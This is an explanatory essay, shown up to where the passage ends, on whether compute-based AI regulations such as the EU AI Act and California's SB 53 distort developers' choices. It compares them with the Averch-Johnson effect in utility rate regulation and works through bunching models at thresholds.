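# Do input-based AI rules distort developers' choices, as rate regulation distorted utility investment?

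## What input-based AI rules are and why they are compared with utility regulation

Input-based AI rules apply to a model because of what went into making it, such as the computing power, the size of the model or the amount of data, and not because of what the finished model does. Under such a rule, a developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model must publish safety documents, test the model for dangerous abilities or report accidents to a public authority. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted rules of this kind to identify the most powerful models.

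In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that when regulators tie a utility's permitted profit to one input, its capital, the utility will buy capital it would not otherwise buy. AI developers may respond in a comparable way to rules based on computing power, by using less of it or counting it differently than they would without those rules.

### Compute, parameters and data

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an answer. During training, computers process a body of examples, the training data, and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which measure the amount of computation, not its speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute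 Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at its rated speed for a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week, and longer in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

The three inputs move together. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out. For standard language models a common approximation is

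C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer who wants to keep C under a ceiling can shrink the model, train it on less text, or do some of each.

Compute became the proxy for capability partly because researchers found scaling laws, which show that a model's errors fall predictably as compute, parameters and data grow. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter, then test the model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs.

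### The rules on the books

The first compute threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the government of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, report how they secured the models' weights (their parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with its own compute threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The thresholds that developers face in late 2026 come from the European Union and three US states.

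The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets the best-known threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute poses "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the Union market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it considers the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its scores on capability tests, and its reach among business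 and individual users. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption but may still face the extra duties.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a lower threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model at all. The indicator is that a model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. This threshold is not decisive either. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model falls inside it even below 10^23. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

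Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, stresses that the one-third test applies only to these downstream companies. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The test allows large additions to very large models. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company can add 10^25 FLOP, as much as the systemic-risk threshold itself, without becoming a provider.

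The 10^25 figure dates from 2023 and is outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls for one from experts and national governments. The EU amended the Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus, applicable from 27 July, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes as aiming to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other laws. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far mostly held compliance talks with companies and expects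 to use formal powers where talks fail.

The American states set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it. Their figure predates the much larger reinforcement-learning runs of recent models, so California's broader count suits current models better. The law also defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, with its affiliates,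 had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

New York and Illinois adopted both thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form on 27 March 2026. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* reports that the version signed in December 2025 classed a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and expressly covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained with the help of a larger one, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The final definition mentions neither the spending threshold nor distilled models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first state law to require a yearly independent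 audit.

| Line | What crossing it brings | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU: above 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (indicator) | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | August 2025; older models by August 2027 |
| EU: above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | All of the above, plus notification within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same dates |
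| EU: modification above one third of the original's compute | Provider duties for the modification only | August 2025 |
| California, New York, Illinois: above 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two | California January 2026; New York and Illinois January 2027 |
| The same states: above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | A published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, regular reports on risks from internal use; in New York and Illinois also a filed disclosure statement and a fee; in Illinois an annual audit | As above, but some Illinois duties, including the audit, from January 2028 |

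Economists call a threshold like these a notch, where a small change in a measured quantity produces a jump in cost or duty. The size of the jump varies a good deal. In California, a young company that crosses 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish information such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, but only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figure for Illinois. The European jump at 10^25 is larger, and largest for developers who release their models under open licences, because they lose an exemption from much of the documentation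 once a model counts as a systemic risk.

The state thresholds may also change. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. Federal policy adds to the uncertainty. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that an executive order of December 2025 called for possible lawsuits against states over AI laws that the administration considers excessive.

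### The comparison with utilities

Electricity, gas and telephone companies often have no competitors, so regulators limit what they may charge. Under rate-of-return regulation, the traditional American method, a utility may recover its operating costs and earn up to a set percentage on the capital it has invested in plant and equipment. If that percentage exceeds what the company pays for capital, every extra dollar of plant raises the profit the regulator allows. Averch and Johnson concluded that such a company would use more capital than it needs to produce its output at the lowest cost, a tendency now called the Averch-Johnson effect. Compute thresholds are similar in one respect, because a legal consequence that matters to the firm depends on how much of one input it uses. But a utility gains a little with each dollar it invests, whereas an AI developer gains from using less compute,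 and gains all at once by staying below the threshold.

### What would count as distortion

In this comparison, a distortion is a choice that a developer makes because of the rule and that costs more, or protects the public less, than the choice it would otherwise have made. Suppose a company planned to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To stay under the European threshold, it stops at 9 × 10^24 and makes the model as capable as planned by hiring more engineers and buying data, which costs more than the compute it saved. The company has paid more for the same capability, and the public gets the model without the presumption that its provider must evaluate it. Compliance costs alone are not a distortion, because legislators who require risk assessments intend developers to pay for them.

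A fall in compute use does not by itself show distortion. Training methods improve, so the same capability takes less compute each year regardless of the law. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, cites research estimating that these gains are equivalent to doubling the compute budget for language models every nine months. At that pace, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train would take half as many nine months later, which would put it below the California and New York thresholds even if its developer had not considered those laws. Expensive chips, scarce data and the difficulty of running very large clusters also give developers reasons to use less compute. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, regard efficiency gains as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention. They add that a developer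 who cuts compute without changing the architecture or algorithm will generally end up with a less capable and so less risky model. That model may be less valuable to customers, but the cut does not defeat the purpose of the law.

The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. That growth doesn't rule out an effect from rules either, because a rule could hold some developers back while the totals kept rising. Measuring the effect would require knowing what the same developers would have done without the rule, which nobody observes directly.

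Developers who face a threshold can respond in four broad ways. The one closest to Averch and Johnson's prediction is real substitution, in which the developer changes how it makes the model. It can use better data instead of more data, distill a small model from a large one, or use less computation in training and more each time someone uses the model. Economists call this a real response.

Relabelling or recounting training compute changes the reported number without changing the model. Developers have scope to do this because there was no standard way to measure training compute, as Heim and Koessler found in 2024, and the laws differ in what they include. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but California's definition does not mention it. California's wording is also open to dispute over how much of the original training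 a developer must count as its own when it starts from another company's model. Recounting may cost a developer little, but it counts as a distortion if it lets a model that legislators meant to cover escape the law's safety duties.

A developer may also change when it releases a model. Providers with models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gave developers a reason to release early. The states' revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can pass the threshold some months before the law treats it as large. These timing changes can make a rule's effect look larger than it is if an observer mistakes a release that moved by a few weeks for a model that the developer would not have built without the rule.

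The remaining possibility is that the developer doesn't change its plans. It trains the model it wanted to train, crosses the threshold and complies. This is likely where complying costs little compared with the value of a larger model, or where the company already does what the law requires. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports mandatory transparency in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as a way to hold developers to safety commitments.

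Only some of the evidence on which response prevails concerns AI. Economic theory predicts what a profit-seeking firm would do under stated assumptions. Statisticians have tested Averch and Johnson's prediction on decades of data from the accounts of real utilities. Researchers studying emissions limits, fuel-economy rules and size thresholds for banks and companies look for bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or products just on the favourable side of a notch, and some separate real responses from changes in reporting. Machine-learning researchers measure how far developers can replace training compute with other inputs. The most direct evidence comes from the chips that manufacturers designed around export limits and the models that developers have trained since the thresholds appeared, but it covers the shortest period.

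## The Averch-Johnson model, step by step

The Averch-Johnson model starts from how American regulators set a utility's prices. A utility that wants to charge more applies to its state's public utility commission, which opens a rate case. In this trial-like proceeding, the company, the commission's staff and customers' representatives submit evidence about what the company spends.

### From costs to allowed revenue

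Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, describe the steps. The commission chooses a test year, either the latest full year or a forecast one, and works out how much revenue the company needs in that year:

allowed revenue = O + D + sB + F

O stands for operating expenses such as fuel, wages and maintenance, D for the year's depreciation, and F for other costs such as property taxes. B is the rate base, what the company originally paid for its plant and equipment minus the depreciation to date. The allowed rate of return, s, is the percentage the company may earn on that base. The commission then sets prices it expects to bring in the total, and those prices stay in force until the next case.

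The commission calculates s as a weighted average of the rates the company pays its investors. In Joskow and Schmalensee's illustration, the company has raised half its capital from bonds at 8 percent, a tenth from preferred stock at 6 percent and the rest from ordinary shareholders. The bonds and preferred stock contribute 4.6 percentage points. No contract states the cost of shareholders' money, so the parties spend much of the hearing arguing about it. If the commission settles on 10 percent, s is 8.6 percent.

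This formula treats operating costs and capital differently. An extra $1 million of wages raises allowed revenue by $1 million, just enough to pay them. An extra $100 million of plant raises allowed revenue by the plant's depreciation plus $8.6 million a year. If investors would have accepted 7.6 percent, the company's owners gain $1 million a year.

In principle that gap should not exist. Since a 1944 Supreme Court decision, regulators have had to let utilities earn enough to recover efficient investments, but no more. But the cost of capital is hard to measure, and a utility that earns less than it cannot finance its operations. Regulators therefore typically set s somewhat high, according to *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes from City University in London. *Regulation of natural monopoly* (Joskow 2007) explains that if investors expect a utility to earn exactly its cost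 of capital, they will value it at its rate base. American electric utilities have been worth more than that in most periods, which suggests that investors usually expected returns above the cost of capital.

### The derivation

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, asked what a monopoly would do if it wanted the largest possible profit and faced only a ceiling on its rate of return. In the usual notation, the firm uses capital K and labour L, where L stands for every input that is not capital. It pays a wage w for each unit of labour and r for the use of each unit of capital. Its revenue, R(K,L), depends on how much it can produce with those inputs and what customers will pay for the output. Depreciation and other costs drop out for simplicity. Profit is then

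R(K,L) − wL − rK

and the regulator requires that

(R − wL)/K ≤ s

with s above r, but below the return the firm would earn if nobody regulated it. Multiplying out the ceiling and subtracting rK from both sides gives another way to write it: profit cannot exceed (s − r)K. Each additional unit of capital raises the maximum permitted profit by s − r, and no other input does.

To find the firm's best choice, economists combine the profit and the ceiling in one expression, the Lagrangian:

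R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

The number λ measures how much profit the firm would gain if the regulator relaxed the ceiling by one dollar. At the best choice, a small change in either input leaves the expression unchanged. Writing R_L and R_K for the revenue that one more unit of labour or capital brings in, this gives two conditions:

(1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0, so R_L = w

R_K − r − λ(R_K − s) = 0, so R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

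Joskow's chapter starts from the same conditions but prints 1 + λ in the last denominator, which is a slip.

The firm follows the ordinary rule for labour, hiring until the last unit brings in just what it costs. But as long as λ lies between 0 and 1, it keeps adding capital even when the last unit brings in less than r, as though capital were cheaper than it is.

The same result follows without λ. When the ceiling binds, profit equals (s − r)K, so the firm wants the largest stock of capital on which it can still earn s. An unregulated firm would stop adding capital when one more unit brought in exactly r, but its average return would then be above s, which the regulator does not allow. If returns diminish, the average return falls as capital is added, so the regulated firm keeps adding it until the average reaches s. By then the last unit brings in less than r.

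This is more capital than the cheapest method of production needs. A firm minimises its costs when the last dollar spent on capital and the last dollar spent on labour add the same amount of output. Here the last dollar of capital adds less, so the firm could produce the same output for less money by moving some spending from capital to labour. Corey (1971) quotes the 1962 proposition that "the firm will substitute capital for the other factor of production".

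### A worked example

Suppose output is Q = √(KL), so capital and labour are equally productive, and each costs 1 per unit. Revenue is 4√Q, so the price is 4/√Q and falls as the firm sells more. These numbers keep the arithmetic short and are not meant to resemble a real utility.

The cheapest way to produce any output Q is to use equal amounts of the two inputs, K = L = Q, which costs 2Q. An unregulated monopoly chooses K = L = 1. Its revenue is 4 and its cost is 2, so its profit is 2. Its return on capital, as the regulator measures it, is (4 − 1)/1 = 3.

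The regulator now caps the return at s. The condition R_L = w becomes K = L³, so revenue is 4L. Substituting these into the ceiling gives 4L − L = sL³, or L² = 3/s. Output and the ratio of capital to labour also equal 3/s.

| Allowed return s | Capital K | Labour L | Output Q | Price | Actual cost | Least possible cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
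| 2 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 3.27 | 3.06 | 3.00 | 1.84 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 1.41 |
| Just above 1 | 5.20 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 2.31 | 6.93 | 6.00 | Near 0 |

The firm wastes about 2 percent of its spending when s is 2, 6 percent when s is 1.5, and 13 percent as s approaches the cost of capital. A lower ceiling causes more waste because the firm has to expand its capital stock further before its average return falls to the ceiling. When s drops from 2 to 1.5, the margin s − r shrinks from 1 to 0.5, but λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The firm therefore treats capital as if it cost 0.67 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, when the true cost is 1. A ceiling of 3 or more would not bind, and the firm would produce efficiently. Many people expect a higher ceiling to cause more waste, because a generous return looks like a stronger reason to accumulate capital. *The Averch-Johnson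 Effect* lists that belief among the common misunderstandings of the model.

Output still rises, from 1 to 1.5 to 2, and the price falls by 29 percent between the first row and the third. Customers of the regulated firm do better than customers of the unregulated one despite the waste, but they would do better still without it. If the firm had used equal amounts of capital and labour, it would have met the ceiling of 2 by producing 1.78 and charging 3.00, instead of the 3.27 in the table. Its profit would have been 1.78, which is 0.06 less than it earns by distorting its mix of inputs.

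A regulator who cares about total benefit would therefore accept some distortion. In the example, total benefit (what customers would be willing to pay for the output, minus what it costs to make) is 6.00 without regulation, 6.74 at s = 2 and 7.07 at s = 1.5. It peaks at 7.13 when s is about 1.29 and falls to 6.93 as s approaches 1. Klevorick and Sheshinski each worked out this best allowed return for the general case in 1971. Joskow points out that a regulator would need to know the firm's technology, input prices and demand to calculate it, and with that knowledge could instead work out the right mix of inputs and penalise the firm for departing from it. The calculation still matters for judging rules, because a rule tied to an input can distort a firm's choices and still leave the public better off than no rule.

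Averch and Johnson also concluded that a firm under this kind of ceiling has a reason to enter other regulated markets even if it loses money there. Suppose the utility with an allowed return of 8.6 percent and a cost of capital of 7.6 percent invests $100 million in a second market that returns only 7 percent. If the regulator looks at both markets together, the company is allowed to earn another $8.6 million. The new market supplies $7 million, and the company can raise prices in the old one to collect the remaining $1.6 million. It ends up $1 million ahead after paying its investors. Competitors in the second market cannot cover their losses this way, so the utility may drive out firms that produce at lower cost. Averch and Johnson had the American telephone and telegraph industry in mind.

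### Gold-plating

As Joskow reports, Elizabeth Bailey showed in 1973 that the Averch-Johnson firm uses every input it buys and gets as much output from its inputs as the technology allows. Its only inefficiency is the proportions in which it combines them. The model therefore doesn't predict gold-plating, where a utility buys equipment it doesn't need in order to enlarge its rate base, though people often call that the Averch-Johnson effect.

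With a ceiling of 2, the monopoly in the example could leave its real operations at K = L = 1 and buy half a unit of idle machinery. Its return would fall from 3 to 2, as the regulator requires, and its profit would be 1.50. It earns more, 1.84, by using additional capital in production, because useful capital, unlike idle capital, adds to revenue as well as to the rate base.

Gold-plating can still be profitable in one situation, which the City notes mention. If demand is so unresponsive that selling more would lower total revenue, the firm no longer wants the output that useful capital would produce. It might then prefer equipment that enlarges the rate base without changing output or price. The basic model also leaves out the possibility of overpaying for capital, because it fixes capital's price. *Regulation and Conspiracy* (1965) points out that higher input prices always hurt an unregulated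 firm but often help determine how much profit a utility may earn.

The difference matters in practice because auditors can find gold-plating. Joskow and Schmalensee describe accountants searching a utility's books for corporate jets and baseball tickets. Averch-Johnson overinvestment is harder to challenge because the plant is in daily use and does what the company bought it to do. A regulator has to show that a cheaper combination of plant, fuel and labour would have done the same job, and the company knows much more about that than the regulator does.

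### Assumptions and objections

The result depends on four main assumptions. The ceiling must bind, meaning that the firm would earn more than s without it. The regulator must enforce it continuously. The allowed return must exceed the cost of capital, because when the two are equal the firm makes no profit whatever mix of inputs it chooses and has no reason to prefer one. The firm must also want to maximise profit. In addition, it needs some freedom to replace labour with capital, because regulation could not distort its mix of inputs if the technology required fixed proportions.

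Some early criticism concerned the mathematics. The capital bias depends on λ being below 1, a condition that is easy to overlook. If λ were above 1, the correction term would change sign and the firm would use too little capital. *Behavior of the Firm under Regulatory Constraint* (Takayama, 1969) corrected the original analysis, and the capital bias still held.

*Input Choices and Rate-of-Return Regulation* (Baumol and Klevorick, 1970) examined several stronger claims that economists had attached to the model. The central claim holds, that the regulated firm uses more capital relative to labour than the cheapest way of producing its output would require. So does the finding that this distortion grows as the allowed return approaches the cost of capital. Two other claims do not always hold. A regulated firm need not produce more than an unregulated one, because it may cut labour by enough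 to offset its extra capital. Nor must it use more capital per unit of labour than it would without regulation, because its output would be different and the cheapest mix can change with scale. The rise in output in the worked example therefore occurs in many cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The assumption of continuous enforcement is much harder to defend. Prices stay fixed between rate cases, a delay economists call regulatory lag. Paul Joskow found that about a third of the electric utilities he studied had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had one. Between reviews, a firm keeps whatever it saves. Suppose the regulator in the example sets the price at 3.27, and the firm must serve the 1.5 units that customers demand at that price. If the firm switches to the cheapest mix of inputs, its cost falls from 3.06 to 3.00 and its profit rises from 1.84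 to 1.90. Its return rises to 2.27, above the ceiling of 2, but the regulator does not act until the next review. If reviews are rare enough, the firm has nearly the same incentive to cut costs as an unregulated one.

Joskow went further in *Inflation and environmental concern* (1974), arguing that economists had misread what regulators wanted. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987) sets out his argument. In his account, commissions try to avoid "conflict and criticism", and customers complain about rising prices, not about profits. While costs are falling, a utility can hold its price steady and earn far more than the official return without facing a hearing, so it has good reason to produce efficiently. When costs rise, the utility has to ask for higher prices repeatedly, and each request brings its rate of return under review. Joskow expected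 biases of the Averch-Johnson kind to matter mainly in such periods, which were not the norm in the decade when economists took up the 1962 model.

Models that include the delay support part of this. Baumol and Klevorick found that lag reduces the bias, and Bailey and Coleman found in 1971 that it may do so at least in part, depending on its length. In some cases in Klevorick's 1973 model, the firm uses too little capital. Joskow and Schmalensee conclude that the original assumption fits only a utility whose prices adjust automatically and continually to every change in its costs, including its cost of capital, and that few if any such utilities have existed. The capital bias therefore persists when delays are short or partial, but long delays can remove or even reverse it.

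Joskow and Noll (1981), in *Regulation in Theory and Practice*, add that a utility triggers most reviews itself, by asking for a price increase, and has a reason to be inefficient only when its profit is close to the level at which it expects a review. Large plants also take years to build, often several times the interval between reviews, so a firm cannot adjust its capital to each decision. Joskow and Noll cite work by Burness and colleagues showing that the type of contract a firm prefers for a new plant depends on the assumption about enforcement. A firm in the Averch-Johnson model prefers a fixed-price contract, while a firm facing the kind of regulator Joskow described prefers one that reimburses the builder's costs.

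Regulators can also disallow spending that they consider unreasonable, as Georgia's commission did in 2023 with $3.3 billion of the cost of two nuclear reactors at the Vogtle plant. This weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because disallowances are typically small.

The result is least robust when the firm pursues a goal other than profit. *Resource Allocation and the Regulated Firm*, a comment on earlier models, considers a company that maximises its sales. Under fairly weak conditions, the ceiling on its return does not affect its behaviour, and any tendency to use too much or too little capital would exist without regulation. Joskow and Noll make the more general point that the bias may grow, shrink, reverse or vanish if the firm's objective or the form of the constraint changes. Managers of a protected monopoly may also make less effort to control costs. Joskow considers this waste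 closer to what policymakers worry about, but the model excludes it by assuming that the firm always gets the most it can from its inputs.

Joskow and Schmalensee think the Averch-Johnson paper's main contribution was to make economists ask how each method of regulation affects a firm's costs, and they consider the capital bias less important. They do believe one version of the bias is real. A utility that buys electricity from an independent generator passes the cost on to its customers and earns nothing on it, but if it builds its own power station, it earns a return on the investment. Regulatory lag doesn't correct this, because the utility gains nothing by reducing a cost that customers cover automatically. The utility therefore prefers to own equipment even when buying the service would be cheaper. Joskow and Schmalensee think this is a main reason American utilities resisted selling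 their power stations when states opened electricity generation to competition.

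## What theory predicts for a compute threshold

A compute threshold encourages developers to use too little compute, the opposite of the Averch-Johnson ceiling's effect on utilities' use of capital. It matters only to developers whose plans put them near the threshold, because using slightly less compute brings no regulatory benefit unless it takes a developer below the threshold.

### Notches and bunching

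Economists have studied notches mostly in tax law. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) describes the American Saver's Credit, a subsidy for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim half of up to $2,000 of savings as a credit, but at $30,001 they could claim only a fifth, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600. In 2010 Jerusalem's property tax charged a higher rate on the whole area of any flat larger than 120 square metres, so crossing that size raised the tax by 1,682 shekels a year. Slemrod repeats a story that some people avoided the higher rate by buying two smaller adjacent flats and removing the wall between them.

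A notch raises the total tax bill by a lump sum, whereas a kink raises only the rate on further income. Someone just past a notch may end up with less money than a person who earned less, so few people should choose to be there. If people respond to the notch, researchers should find bunching on the favourable side and a "hole", a range with unusually few people, on the other.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found both in Pakistani income tax records for 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket applied one rate to a person's entire income, so the tax bill jumped at every cutoff. Taxpayers in a range just above each cutoff could have worked less and taken home more by reducing their income to the cutoff. If everyone were well informed and could adjust freely, nobody would be in that range. Yet about 90 percent of the wage earners there did not respond, and neither did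 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to taxpayers who misunderstood or overlooked the tax schedule, and they calculate that wage earners would have bunched ten times as much without such obstacles.

The bunching was large even though people's underlying flexibility was small. Among the self-employed, a 10 percent rise in the share of extra income they kept would have raised taxable earnings by only 1 to 3 percent. They bunched because a notch is a very strong incentive, so a cluster of AI models just below a compute threshold would not prove that developers can easily replace compute with other inputs.

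It also would not prove that developers had changed how they build models. Slemrod proposes that people respond to taxes most readily by changing the timing of a transaction, next by changing how they account for it, and least by changing what they actually do. Companies also design products to fall on the favorable side of a legal line. When Chile taxed cars far more heavily than panel trucks, companies soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

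### A developer near the threshold

A small model shows which developers would hold back. Let q be the capability of the model a developer wants to build, C its spending on compute that the law counts, and X its spending on everything else that improves the model, such as engineers, better data and computation at the time of use. Suppose that

q = √(CX)

This has the same form as the production function in the utility example, so the cheapest way to reach any q is again to spend equally on both, C = X = q, for a total of 2q. How far real developers can substitute one for the other has to be measured.

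Now the law sets a threshold at C = T, and crossing it costs the developer F. That figure covers staff time, audits, delay and expected fines, minus any benefit such as customers' trust. A developer that wants q above T can keep its compute at T and spend X = q²/T on the rest. Its extra cost, compared with the cheapest mix, is

T + q²/T − 2q = (q − T)²/T

A developer stays at the threshold if this is less than F, which means q is below T + √(FT). Developers with plans between T and that figure therefore bunch at the threshold. As an example, suppose T = 100 and each unit is $1 million.

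| Capability wanted (q) | Cheapest cost | Cost with compute held at 100 | Extra cost | Choice if F = 1 | Choice if F = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 210 | 210.25 | 0.25 | Stay at 100 | Stay at 100 |
| 110 | 220 | 221 | 1 | Indifferent | Stay at 100 |
| 130 | 260 | 269 | 9 | Cross | Stay at 100 |
| 150 | 300 | 325 | 25 | Cross | Indifferent |
| 200 | 400 | 500 | 100 | Cross | Cross |

A compliance cost of $1 million, 1 percent of the compute bill at the threshold, is enough to hold back developers who planned to exceed the threshold by up to 10 percent. The extra cost of moving away from the cheapest mix of inputs rises with the square of the distance, so a small move adds almost nothing. A compliance cost of $25 million holds back developers who planned to exceed the threshold by up to 50 percent, which leaves a hole in the distribution because no developer chooses an amount of compute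 in that range.

The threshold changes what developers train only if their planned compute falls in the window. If planned compute were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 4 percent of the models planned between one and ten times the threshold would fall in the window at F = 1, and about 18 percent at F = 25.

### Wasted spending and lost oversight

In the model, a developer never wastes more than the compliance cost F by holding back, because it could cross the threshold and pay F instead. If plans are spread evenly across the window, the average waste is a third of F. Halving F reduces the number of developers who hold back by 29 percent and the total waste by 65 percent. The economic losses from real exemptions may be small too. *Threshold-based-exemption in environmental regulation and firms dynamics* fits a model to California's carbon market, where firms cluster at the emissions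 threshold below which they are exempt, and finds that abolishing the exemption would raise output by 0.05 percent.

The public may lose more from the missing oversight than from the wasted spending. A developer that wants q = 140 and faces F = 25 spends an extra 16 to stay at the threshold, whereas complying would have taken 25 in tests, reports and audits. Society spends 9 less than if the developer had complied, but loses whatever protection the tests and reports would have provided. Legislators who impose duties costing 25 presumably expect them to prevent more than 25 of harm. If they are right, the lost protection exceeds the wasted spending for every developer in the window.

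The balance changes if the developer builds a less capable model instead of replacing compute. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, analysed rules that apply only to firms producing more than a set quantity, where regulation reduces the harm from each unit but doesn't eliminate it. The most productive firms exceed the limit and comply, less productive firms cut output to the limit, and the rest would have produced less than the limit anyway. If the regulator raises the limit slightly, some firms that had been complying cut output to the new limit. These firms were indifferent between complying and producing at the limit, so the compliance costs they save exactly offset the profits they give up, and the effect of their switch on society depends on the change in harm.

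A firm that drops below the threshold to avoid regulation can leave the public better or worse off. Suppose a firm would produce 140 units under regulation and 100 if exempt, and that each exempt unit causes 0.3 of harm. If regulation cuts the harm to 0.1 per unit, the regulated firm causes total harm of 14 and the exempt firm 30, so the public loses when the firm drops below the threshold. If regulation cuts the harm only to 0.25 per unit, the regulated firm causes total harm of 35, so the public gains. Kaplow shows that firms can have too little incentive to drop below the threshold as well as too much, and that even a threshold no firm exceeds can be better than no rule.

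For AI, this gives some support to Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer who simply cuts compute ends up with a less capable and less risky model. It doesn't support the argument when the developer makes up the difference with other inputs, because the public then faces an equally capable model with less oversight.

### Easier substitution, uncertain counts and moving thresholds

The window is wider when developers can easily replace compute with other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms respond to a 10 percent rise in the price of compute relative to other inputs by cutting their ratio of compute to other inputs by about 5 percent. The formula √(CX) has an elasticity of 1. The table shows the highest q at which a developer stays at 100, with the two inputs equally important in each case.

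| Elasticity of substitution | F = 1 | F = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 107 | 130 |
| 1 | 110 | 150 |
| 2 | 115 | 183 |

A fourfold difference in elasticity roughly doubles the width of the window when F is 1. Even a developer that could not replace compute at all might stop at the threshold and accept a slightly weaker model, because making a model slightly smaller than its most profitable size also reduces profit only slightly. Developers can also change how they use the compute that counts towards the threshold. Epoch AI notes in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that training techniques differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute. A developer near the threshold has a reason to favour the techniques that add the most per operation, even if they cost more.

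Developers may not know their final count when they plan a model, partly because California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose the count is equally likely to end up anywhere within 5 units of the plan. A developer then has to plan for 95 to be certain of staying under 100. If F is 1, developers that would have used between 95 and about 99.6 plan for 95. Those that would have used between about 99.6 and 107.6 trim their plans by 5 percent and accept some risk of crossing. If F is 25, all developers that would have used between 95 and about 144 plan for 95. Uncertainty thus affects some developers whose preferred model was under the threshold.

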